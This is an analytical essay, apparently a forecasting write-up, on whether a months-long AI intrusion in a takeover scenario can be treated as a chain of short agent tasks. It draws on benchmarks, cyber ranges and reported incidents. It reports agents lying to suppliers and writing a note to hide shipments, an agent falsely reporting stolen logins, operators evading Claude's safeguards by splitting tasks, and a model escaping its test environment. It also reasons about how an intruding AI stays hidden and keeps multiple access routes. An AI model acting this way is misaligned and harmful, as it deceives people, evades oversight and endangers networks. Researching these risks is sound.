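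Failures caused by a lack of narrow expertise don't support any of the counts, because a task's length is only a stand-in for the skills it needs. A 480-hour campaign has a lower success rate than an eight-hour job because it is more likely to include something the agent can't do. A forecaster who already knows which skills the campaign needs learns little more from its length. Gaps in expertise could also produce a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Chan doubts that they explain much of the failure on METR's tasks, since models know the relevant fields well, but thinks they could matter more for large projects elsewhere.

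Chan thinks poor management of time and resources is a neglected explanation. Agents often misjudge how long their work takes or persist with a failing approach. A fixed limit of eight hours for each link in the chain would stop an agent from spending three weeks on a tool that will never work. But the planner would still have to decide whether to try another tool or another way into the network, and that decision depends on how much time is left in the whole campaign.

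*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives some direct evidence about taste. It tested how well models make choices in long tasks when the better option depends on later work. On average, accuracy was lower when the consequences of the choice lay further ahead. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest barely helped, changing accuracy by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models reasoned longest about the choices they did worst on, which suggests that they could identify the hard ones but lacked the information to make them well. An intruder that has to pick a hiding place in the first week faces a similar problem, and a fresh agent would choose no better.

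## What must carry over from one step to the next?

At any one time, a language model can work only with the text in its context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or parts of words). *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models with windows of 100,000 to 2 million tokens. A year later, the agents in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks. A twelve-week intrusion wouldn't fit in one window either. Even a single agent running it from start to finish would go through many windows, and at each change it would be in much the same position as a stranger taking over the job.

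### Summaries, files and fresh sessions

The crudest way to continue past the end of the context window is to drop the oldest text. The agent in Vending-Bench, which runs a simulated vending machine, saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. A model can also summarise its work when the window is nearly full and continue from the summary, but it has to choose what to keep before it knows what will matter. A model that has broken into a network might leave out of its summary that a server responded oddly on day four, and by day 30 nothing would suggest to it that the server is a decoy.

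Agents can also keep notes in files outside the context window. Files can hold far more than a summary, but they help only if a later session opens them and finds the relevant note. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first Vending-Bench, wrote itself a long summary every day but never looked one up.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a short program that started a new session whenever an agent finished one. Each session began in a clean environment with the same instructions. The agent read the project's notes, picked a problem, worked on it, saved its code and stopped. An agent claimed a problem by creating a small text file named after it, so that the other 15 agents would work on different problems.

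Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, also divides the roles, as its engineer Wilson Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Planners write tasks but no code. Each worker receives one task, has no information about the wider project and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a written handoff that covers what it did, what it found, any concerns, and any departures from the plan.

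Even so, notes go stale and agents drift. Cursor told its agents to rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to them. In an earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reported that the system still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision. A handover can therefore help as well as hurt, as it did in Zhao's arithmetic experiments.

### What the notes have to contain

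A months-long operation has to preserve at least six things, and some of them are much easier to write down than others.

| What must persist | What notes can carry | What is easily lost |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The instruction, word for word | Expectations that nobody wrote down |
| The plan and its reasons | The plan and the main reasons for it | Rejected options, and how firm each reason was |
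| The state of the work | Almost everything a later agent can inspect for itself | Recent changes, and anything hidden from view |
| Knowledge of what failed | What the agent tried and what happened | Why it failed, and whether it would fail again |
| Dealings with other people | Every written message | What the other person suspects |
| Time and remaining resources | Dates, deadlines and balances | A sense of when to hurry, wait or give up |

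An agent can lose track of even its goal, which looks like the safest of these because software can easily copy the instruction into every new window. Lin's first attempt at a web browser, with a single agent and a detailed written plan, failed quickly. The agent lost track of what it was doing and kept stopping to announce success. Later models and a better system largely fixed this, but then gaps in the instructions became the problem. Lin had told the agents to implement the web's technical standards, and they spent their effort on obscure features that hardly any website uses. He had also taken it for granted that the browser should be reasonably fast, and the agents began to balance speed against their other goals only when he wrote this down and enforced time limits.

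### Ten minutes each

The research organisation Ought has already tried a small human version of the relay of strangers that a commenter on the Redwood Research post proposed. From September to November 2018, each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes and then passed it to somebody who had never seen it. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), the software enforced the time limit but let the players divide the work as they liked. The problems were mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require a program to solve and have answers that the site can check.

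In Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay*, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so even at 90 minutes each, people working alone could have solved 32 in the same time. However, only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five players, so some of the other 15 probably failed because they got too few turns, not because of the handovers. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

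The players' difficulties are more informative than the totals. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 players spent almost seven hours on one problem, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. Nobody had time to understand both the problem and the program well enough to find it.

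The relay's success rate is a poor guide to what agents could do, because ten minutes is a very short step and models read far faster than people. In the relay, strangers could easily take over a well-defined job but had trouble finding a mistake that the notes didn't mention, and that pattern seems more likely to hold for agents.

Longer notes are not always better. Goldhaber and Evans cite an experiment in which people passed on limited information about how to use a tool. Those who received a theory of why it worked sometimes did worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early. An intruder's notes should probably record the reasons for earlier choices, but a confident but wrong explanation of the defenders' behavior could do more harm than no explanation.

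### A compiler and a browser

The best-documented long runs of 2026 are software projects. Carlini's agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C, using Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access. Lin's agents wrote a browser, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Some details of the browser come from an interview in Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026).

| | C compiler (Carlini) | Web browser (Lin) |
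|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions | About a week for the longest run |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak |
| Size | 100,000 lines | Over a million lines |
| Human help | Building and improving the tests | New instructions between runs, none during a run |
| Checkpoints | Compiler test suites, comparison with an established compiler | Compiler errors, web standards, reference screenshots |
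| What went wrong | New features broke old ones, and the compiled programs ran slowly | The first design could not grow into a full browser, and JavaScript was still off in January |

Both products work to a degree. The compiler, which cost just under $20,000 to produce, can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. Goldman reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (2026) that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works". In another project, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another. The result passed the automated tests, but Lin said it still needed careful review.

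Nobody steered the agents during these runs, but people revised the tests and instructions the agents worked from. Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' tests and feedback. He watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Each agent started with an empty context window, so Carlini was the only participant who could remember what had gone wrong across all 2,000 sessions. In the browser project, Lin and his colleagues recognised that the first design would not work, traced the problem to their own instructions and wrote better ones.

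These hours were a small part of the total work, but they covered the plan, the reasons for it and much of the knowledge of what had failed. In a takeover scenario without human accomplices, an agent would have to do this supervising and follow the project across many windows. The two projects are therefore better evidence that agents can hand over the work than that they can hand over its supervision.

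Lin also found that links don't have to be perfect. When the system required every saved change to be free of errors, a single typo could halt it, because many agents rushed to fix the typo and got in each other's way. When he allowed small errors, the agents fixed them soon afterwards and the error rate stayed low and steady. In a later run, the code was badly broken after a major restructuring, and the agents got it working again within a few days. A chain can survive many failed links if the failures stay visible and can still be repaired later, which is true of programming errors but not of a triggered alarm.

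### How much the tests supplied

In both projects, other people had already written down what the finished product should do, an advantage few operations have. A fresh agent could run the compiler's test suite to learn the goal, the state of the work and what to do next, because each failing test was a job still to be done. If a test that had passed the day before now failed, the agent knew that a recent change had broken something, even if nobody had left a note.

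While there were hundreds of failing tests, each of the 16 agents could work on a different one. Compiling the core of Linux, however, was one giant job. The agents all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this with GCC, a mature compiler that already does the job correctly. He had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler the rest. If the result failed, the problem was in the files the new compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down from there. Each agent could then work on different files. What looked like one long task could be split into short ones because a finished version of the same product already existed.

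Even with these aids, the project reached a limit. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. The compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all its optimisations turned off. One stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs still depended on GCC.

The programmer Simon Willison repeated his prediction that an AI-built browser would appear by 2029, and that existing test collections would be the "cheat code", in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a comment on Lin's post of the same name. In March 2026, Cotra thought that agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks like these two. Her estimate at the time was much lower for the less precisely specified tasks in METR's suite, which suggests that a good specification can make up for much missing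 memory.

An intruding agent can test a tool it is building against a copy of the known software, but it has no finished version of the intrusion to compare its work with. The nearest thing it has is its own map of the network, which contains mistakes.

### A simulated year

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent stays coherent when it has no test suite to check its work. In the original version from Andon Labs, an AI testing company, the agent ran a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices, all of which were easy individually. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times for up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it.

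But every model had runs that failed, usually over something trivial. A supplier would give a delivery date, and the agent would try to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. One run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI. OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its actions instead of carrying them out, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

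The agents had most of the relevant facts, but they went wrong by acting for weeks on a false belief about the state of the work. A full memory doesn't seem to have been the cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its context window filled, and across models the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

Futurism describes another early trial, in which an agent ran a real kiosk in a newspaper's offices with $1,000. The agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

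Today's strongest models no longer collapse like this in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a full simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached an average of $15,515, and the top models kept working at a steady rate all year. Their trading could still improve a lot. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

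However, the person in the original test got through 67 simulated days in five hours. At that pace, a simulated year would take about 27 hours, or perhaps somewhat more with the added complications. The result shows that an agent can keep a simple business consistent over thousands of messages, but running that business for a simulated year takes less working time than one week-long link of the campaign.

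Coherence can also preserve an unhelpful idea. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, November 2026), a Chinese news report, described how Claude Fable 5.2 spent a year running a vending machine and suspected the whole time that it was in a test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and wondered whether its trading partners were real. It was right about the test, but it placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. An intruder that treated every server as a decoy would be just as consistent but would get little done.

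### Keeping time

Notes can record the date and the money left, but an agent also has to act on them. Carlini writes that Claude can't tell time and will run tests for hours instead of making progress, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests. His observation fits Chan's view that poor time management is a neglected cause of failure on long tasks.

The problem is starker when agents run real businesses. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) reported on seven agents that each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, and one slept for over 40 hours in a row. Waiting for customers may be sensible, but not sleeping through more than half of a three-day deadline.

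A newer test of stronger models had a similar result. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real online businesses that made 12 sales and lost $2,742 between them. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Few people could make a new company profitable in 77 hours, so we can't infer much about coherence from the losses. They do suggest that success in a simulated market is weak evidence about scenario steps in which AI systems must build up their own money.

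### People who remember

Agents already deceive people in simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old distributor's prices. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes, as a policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments, so notes can carry a habit of deception from one context window to the next.

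Keeping up a particular lie is harder. The new supplier had no earlier statements from the agent to check this one against, while someone who has exchanged messages with an agent for ten weeks has plenty. Andon Labs says that models misremember prices all the time, and it had to separate these slips from deliberate lies. Someone being deceived wouldn't need to, because an accidental contradiction is just as suspicious.

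Suppose the 480-hour campaign includes 20 hours spent posing as a contractor and writing to one employee over ten weeks. The whole exchange might come to 20,000 words, which fits easily in one context window. A fresh agent could read all of it before each reply, so memory needn't be the main obstacle. But splitting those 20 hours into short tasks would still help the intruder very little, because every reply has to fit everything that came before, the intruder has no test for whether the employee still believes the story, and a message that reveals the deception can't be taken back.

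The work should therefore count as one task, even though agents can easily pass the record to one another. It takes few hours, and by the rough rule an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 67% chance of completing it. That figure is probably too high, since none of the tasks in METR's suite involve repeated dealings with people. The difficulty also grows quickly with the number of people involved. If the agent deceives ten employees who know one another, 45 pairs could compare what they have heard.

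Most of a technical intrusion can be handed over in writing. The next agent can read or inspect maps, passwords, tools, copied files and lists of failed attempts, and the software projects are most relevant to this kind of work. Suppose it fills 400 of the 480 hours, learning how one unfamiliar system behaves takes another 60, and the exchange with the employee takes the remaining 20. The chain count is then reasonable for the 400 hours. The other two parts have chances of success of 40% and 67%, or 27% for both if they are independent, and good notes would do little to raise that.

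The proportions would be very different in other scenario steps. If AI systems had to win the trust of a dozen officials and keep it for a year, perhaps only research and scheduling could be handed over safely. Counting the work as one task would then be the better starting point.

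## What do simulated and real intrusions show?

Researchers can test intrusions more directly than any other step in the scenario. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives models separate hacking tasks and estimates a time horizon from the results. It also tests models on cyber ranges, where an attack takes many connected steps. If models did well on the separate tasks but badly on the ranges, that would suggest that joining the steps is hard in itself.

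### Separate tasks and whole networks

AISI's narrow suite has 96 self-contained tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a compiled program does. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how AISI uses them to calculate a time horizon. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI deliberately keeps each model's token limit tight, at 2.5 million per task, because otherwise the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

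In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on this suite had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rose well above that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

AISI leaves its ranges out of the horizon estimates because it had only two at the time. The first, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The second, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial systems.

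AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A further-trained version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

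Models that almost never failed tasks of eight to 12 hours failed a 20-hour range about half the time. Token limits don't explain the difference, because models could use up to 100 million tokens on the range, or five million per hour of expert work, compared with at most 0.3 million per hour on the six long tasks.

The range was harder than its extra length alone would explain. If the chance of failing were constant for each hour of work, a model that completes 60% of 20-hour jobs should complete about 82% of eight-hour ones. It would then have a 29% chance of completing six such tasks once each, but Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

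That could be because the model had to choose among many machines, remember what it had found and keep to a plan, or because one of the 32 steps was unusually hard. The Last Ones is a single task, and METR's suite contains tasks of similar length, some of which the same agent always solves and others it never solves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that a model's progress through a range doesn't show whether it stalled because it lacked the skill for one step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

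The same post addresses this more directly by comparing models with similar skill at separate tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the narrow suite. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about where the older Opus 4.5 did. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on the narrow suite but fell behind the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. If success in a long attack depended only on skill at the separate tasks, the models in each pair should have had more similar results on the range. However, AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges, and the narrow suite may not test a skill that GLM-5.2 needed after step 11.

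### What 30% on 32 steps implies

If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of attempts would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time (0.3^(1/32)), and one that finished 60% would succeed 98.4% of the time. The later checkpoint's chance of failing a step would then be 1.6%, less than half the earlier one's 3.7%.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with one from 26% to 88%, so the later checkpoint may not be better on this range. The rate also depends on the unit. Dividing the same attack into its nine milestones gives success rates of 87% and 94% per milestone.

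It is doubtful that the steps are independent. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, three of which completed all 32, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. If each step had a constant 96.3% chance of success, failed attempts should have ended after about 12 steps on average. The model got through the early steps more reliably than that rate implies, and then either met harder steps or ran short of tokens.

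A failed command doesn't end an attempt on a range, either. The agent can try something else until its budget runs out, so the 96.3% is its chance of eventually getting past a step. A forecaster who treats that figure as the success rate of a single try, and then adds the benefit of checkpoints and retries, counts the retries twice.

A larger token budget might not have helped the best model much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on The Last Ones as their token use grew. Three were still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens, but the best model, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, had levelled off short of the maximum. Its remaining failures therefore look more like wrong turns or obstacles it couldn't get past than random slips, which another try would often fix.

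All these results come from networks where mistakes have few consequences. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The attack also begins after the intruder has gained access, and the expert's 20 hours leave out the work of getting in.

### A network with no planted way in

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately build in a route through it. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and their goal was to gain administrative control of the research part.

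Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These hours are running times, so they don't measure either model's time horizon.

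The jump from no successes to nothing but successes has two possible explanations. One is that small gains per step compound over a long chain. Over 32 steps, raising the success rate per step from 93% to 99.8% raises the chance of finishing from about 10% to about 94%. The other is that the older model lacked an ability that some step required, which seems more likely here. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. One would expect this if the main obstacle was a difficult piece of research, an explanation that also fits the longest-stretch count better than accumulating errors does.

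Zero Energy also shows a practical problem with counting an operation as a chain of short tasks. The network had no planted route and therefore no fixed list of steps, so observers could identify the steps only as the models found a way through.

The result still falls well short of a months-long operation against a real target. Zorz (2026) lists the test's limits in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. It ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to incidents. One important Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines, a step the designers had meant to be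 necessary.

Even with those limits, the result weakens any argument that agents can do separate tasks but can't connect them. In April, the best model completed the attack on a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. By November, a newer model completed the attack on a hardened network every time, as long as no one was actively defending it.

### Scoring the steps and the whole

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, has proposed a way of scoring operations that combines the counts. Its earlier work, *CyScenarioBench*, describes models that did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put tasks in order, follow a branching plan or fix their own errors.

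Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* has evaluators divide an operation into steps and give each one a difficulty score, usually between 0 and 10. A newcomer to security research could manage a step below 4, and 7 or more calls for an expert. Planning gets a single score for the whole operation. The total is

planning/5 + ln(Σ e^(sᵢ) − (n − 1))

where sᵢ is the score of step i and n is the number of steps. Because of the exponentials, the hardest step largely determines the total. If one step in a sixty-step campaign scored 9.0 and the rest 3.0, the easy steps would add only 0.1. But sixty steps that all scored 3.0 would total 7.0 before planning, so a long series of easy jobs would count as work for an expert.

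Irregular tried the method on a ten-step scenario based on a Russian espionage group's known techniques. The hardest step scored 3.4 and the whole operation scored 5.4. Planning accounted for 0.8 points of the difference, which leaves about 1.2 for the other nine steps.

The scores rest on experts' judgement of what people find hard, and the weight given to planning is Irregular's current best estimate. A forecaster can't convert a score of 5.4 into a chance of success. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that one mistake ends the operation. It treats staying hidden as extra difficulty, usually a small amount. For example, a step that scores 3.0 for its technical work and 1.9 for stealth scores 3.2 altogether. That may be reasonable for a single step, but it probably understates the difficulty of staying hidden through sixty steps.

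### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the best-known real case. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

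Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. It surveyed networks, found weaknesses, tested stolen logins, sorted through data and wrote up the results. People chose the targets and built the software that directed the agents. They also stepped in perhaps four to six times in each intrusion to make decisions, including whether to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen logins to go deeper into the network, and which data to take.

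The operators had divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless out of context, and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. They did this partly to get around its safeguards, but it also meant that the agents carried out many of these tasks without knowing what the whole operation was for, much as Cursor's workers wrote parts of a browser. Claude kept written records throughout, which let the operators resume after interruptions. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term use.

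The main technical failure was false reporting. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic describes this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because people had to check the results. In a chain with no checks, nothing would have flagged these errors when they occurred. A false login is soon discovered, but nobody has a reason to recheck a server wrongly reported to hold nothing valuable.

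The 80–90% figure measures the amount of work, and people still made the decisions on which the rest depended. Like the compiler and browser projects, the case is better evidence that agents can do the individual tasks than that they can manage the whole sequence. The account also comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and outside security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for them to check it.

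Cases from 2026 seem to involve less human direction. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. In August, suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen concludes that AI can now carry out much of an intrusion on its own, with people intervening only at critical decision points. The company sells cyber defence, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but no human seems to have operated the July attack.

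It doesn't include a case of an agent holding hidden access for months. Irregular mentions a recent intrusion in which a swarm of agents kept going for several days across separately protected systems. That is long for AI agents but short compared with the espionage campaigns that takeover scenarios resemble.

### How long human intruders stay

Many human intrusions are short as well. Mandiant, Google's security company, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median intruder in its 2024 investigations went undetected for 11 days. When attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom, the median was five days. Espionage can last far longer. In September 2025, Google described a campaign by suspected Chinese spies who had stayed in networks for an average of 393 days. US agencies said in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some critical infrastructure for at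 least five years.

These stays are measured in calendar time, but they matter to a forecast because an intruder can be discovered even while idle. If discovery were equally likely every day, an intruder with a median stay of 11 days would have about a 0.5% chance of lasting the twelve weeks of the example campaign. One with an average stay of 393 days would have an 81% chance. The lower figure is too low for a spy, since many short stays end when a criminal chooses to end them, and both figures leave out intruders who were never found. Still, the difference is large enough that an intruder's skill at hiding could matter more than how many hours the technical work takes.

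Agents might avoid some of this risk by working faster. If the median time to detection is 11 days, an agent that finished the campaign in a week would have a 64% chance of staying undetected. But fast work can be conspicuous. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Speed also doesn't help if the agent needs to keep its access afterwards.

Human intruders often split the work among specialists. Some criminals, known as initial access brokers, break into networks and sell the access to others. Ransomware developers rent their software to partners who carry out the attacks. Internal messages leaked from the ransomware group Conti in 2022 showed that it had salaried staff in separate teams for programming, testing, breaking in and negotiating with victims.

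The trade in access is good evidence that an intrusion can be split where the access is sold, because the buyer may be a stranger who knows little about how the seller got in. The evidence that the later work can be split into day-long pieces is weaker, because Conti's specialists worked at the group for months and could ask managers and colleagues questions.

### Second tries when somebody is watching

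AISI starts every attempt on a range with a fresh copy of the network. A model with a 30% chance of success would therefore have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Defenders of a real network may remember the first attempt. If each failure halved the chance of the next attempt, the chance of succeeding at least once in three would be 45%. If the first failure led defenders to shut the intruder out for good, it would stay at 30%.

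An intruder who doesn't care which network it enters can move on after a failure. The 2025 espionage group tried about thirty targets and needed to get into only some of them. But one failure can affect the work against every target at once, as it did when Anthropic identified the group's activity and banned its accounts. Agents running on their own hardware would not be exposed to such a ban, though they might still reuse tools or servers that defenders had learned to recognise.

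A test by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, shows that detection doesn't always end an intrusion. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the agency's red team, specialists who attack a network to test it, used the same plan against two American infrastructure organisations. At one, staff caught the first piece of malicious software and disconnected the affected machines after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The red team still took over the whole Windows network and reached the systems the organisation considered most sensitive. At the other, nobody responded, and the red team read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed.

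So skilled people got second tries even against defenders who reacted within minutes. The earlier checkpoint calculation assumed that 5% of detected failures permanently expose an operation. This test gives no reason to think that figure is too low, but it can't confirm it either, because three detections that didn't end the operation are too few to rule out even a rate of 50%. The red team also only had to reach its goal, not keep its access for months while the defenders investigated.

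There is little data on how AI agents cope with defenders who respond. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the security company Alias Robotics, reports one test in which the company's automated defender closed off routes and changed rules during an attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. The company was promoting its own defensive software, and that range is too wide to use in a forecast. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), argues that tests now need active defenders because simpler settings have become too easy for agents. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

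An intruder can prepare for detection by keeping several separate ways into a network. The number of second tries this gives it depends partly on how well it keeps them separate. Suppose that defenders have a 10% chance each week of finding one way in, however many remain, and that the intruder can't replace those it loses. With one way in, the intruder has a 28% chance of lasting twelve weeks. With three, it has an 89% chance if finding one doesn't help the defenders find the others. If the first discovery leads them to all three, the chance is 28% again, and the operation leaves no more room for error than a single task.

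## How far does the choice move a forecast?

Suppose that the longest 50% horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, roughly what reporters gave for the strongest models that month. If the campaign counts as one task, an agent has even odds of completing it when its horizon reaches 480 hours. That takes 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months, which gives a date of December 2027. METR's two doubling times from the January suite, 2.9 and 4.3 months, give October 2027 and March 2028. A wider range of 2.3 to five months gives July 2027 to May 2028. These dates illustrate the arithmetic and aren't predictions, since the campaign is invented and the trend may not hold for tasks that long.

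If the operation counts as a chain of sixty eight-hour links, each link must succeed with probability 0.5^(1/60), or 98.9%, for the whole chain to have a 50% chance of success. If the agent gets three attempts at each link and the checks are perfect, a link fails only when all three attempts fail. Each attempt can then fail 22.6% of the time, because 0.226³ is about 1.15%. Assuming a constant hazard rate, an agent that succeeds on 77.4% of eight-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 22 hours. The other rows of the table use the same model, with allowances for silent errors and exposure.

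| How the forecaster counts | 50% horizon needed for even odds | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One task of 480 hours | 480 hours | December 2027 |
| Sixty links, no retries | 480 hours | December 2027 |
| Sixty links, three attempts, perfect checks | 22 hours | August 2026 |
| As above, but one failure in ten is silent | 54 hours | January 2027 |
| As above, and 5% of detected failures expose the operation | 73 hours | February 2027 |
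| Three attempts, four failures in ten silent, no exposure | 194 hours | July 2027 |
| Longest stretch only, 60 hours | 60 hours | January 2027 |
| 400 hours in links (three attempts, one failure in ten silent) and 80 hours with a single attempt | 121 hours | May 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are 16 months apart, and both come from rows that divide the campaign into sixty links. Treating the campaign as a chain therefore does little to narrow the range of dates. A forecaster also has to decide how often the agent can retry and how many of its errors the checks catch.

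The August 2026 date has already passed. That is only a weak reason to doubt perfect checks, because few people may have tried such a campaign and a successful intruder would keep quiet. The last row is probably the most realistic, since it allows for work that an intruder can't hand over or repeat.

Using a 50% chance of success as the threshold is also a choice. Raising it to 80% delays the one-task date by six months, to June 2028. With perfect checks, the same change delays the chain's date by only two months, to October 2026, because a slightly better agent rarely fails three times in a row.

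*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for the opposite adjustment. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so holding AI systems to the same success rate at every length understates their progress. Measured against human success rates instead, AI systems would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026–2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR has given its data on human success rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. If skilled people would complete only one such campaign in five, an agent could match them with a horizon of 207 hours, which the trend reaches in August 2027. The human success rate is a useful standard for comparing agents with human intruders, but if a scenario depends on one particular operation, that operation still has to succeed.

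### Success rates that are too high to measure

The 98.9% success rate in the chain without retries is close to the limit of what anyone can measure. According to METR, fitting a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, but its January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be fair and correctly scored. If 2% were broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

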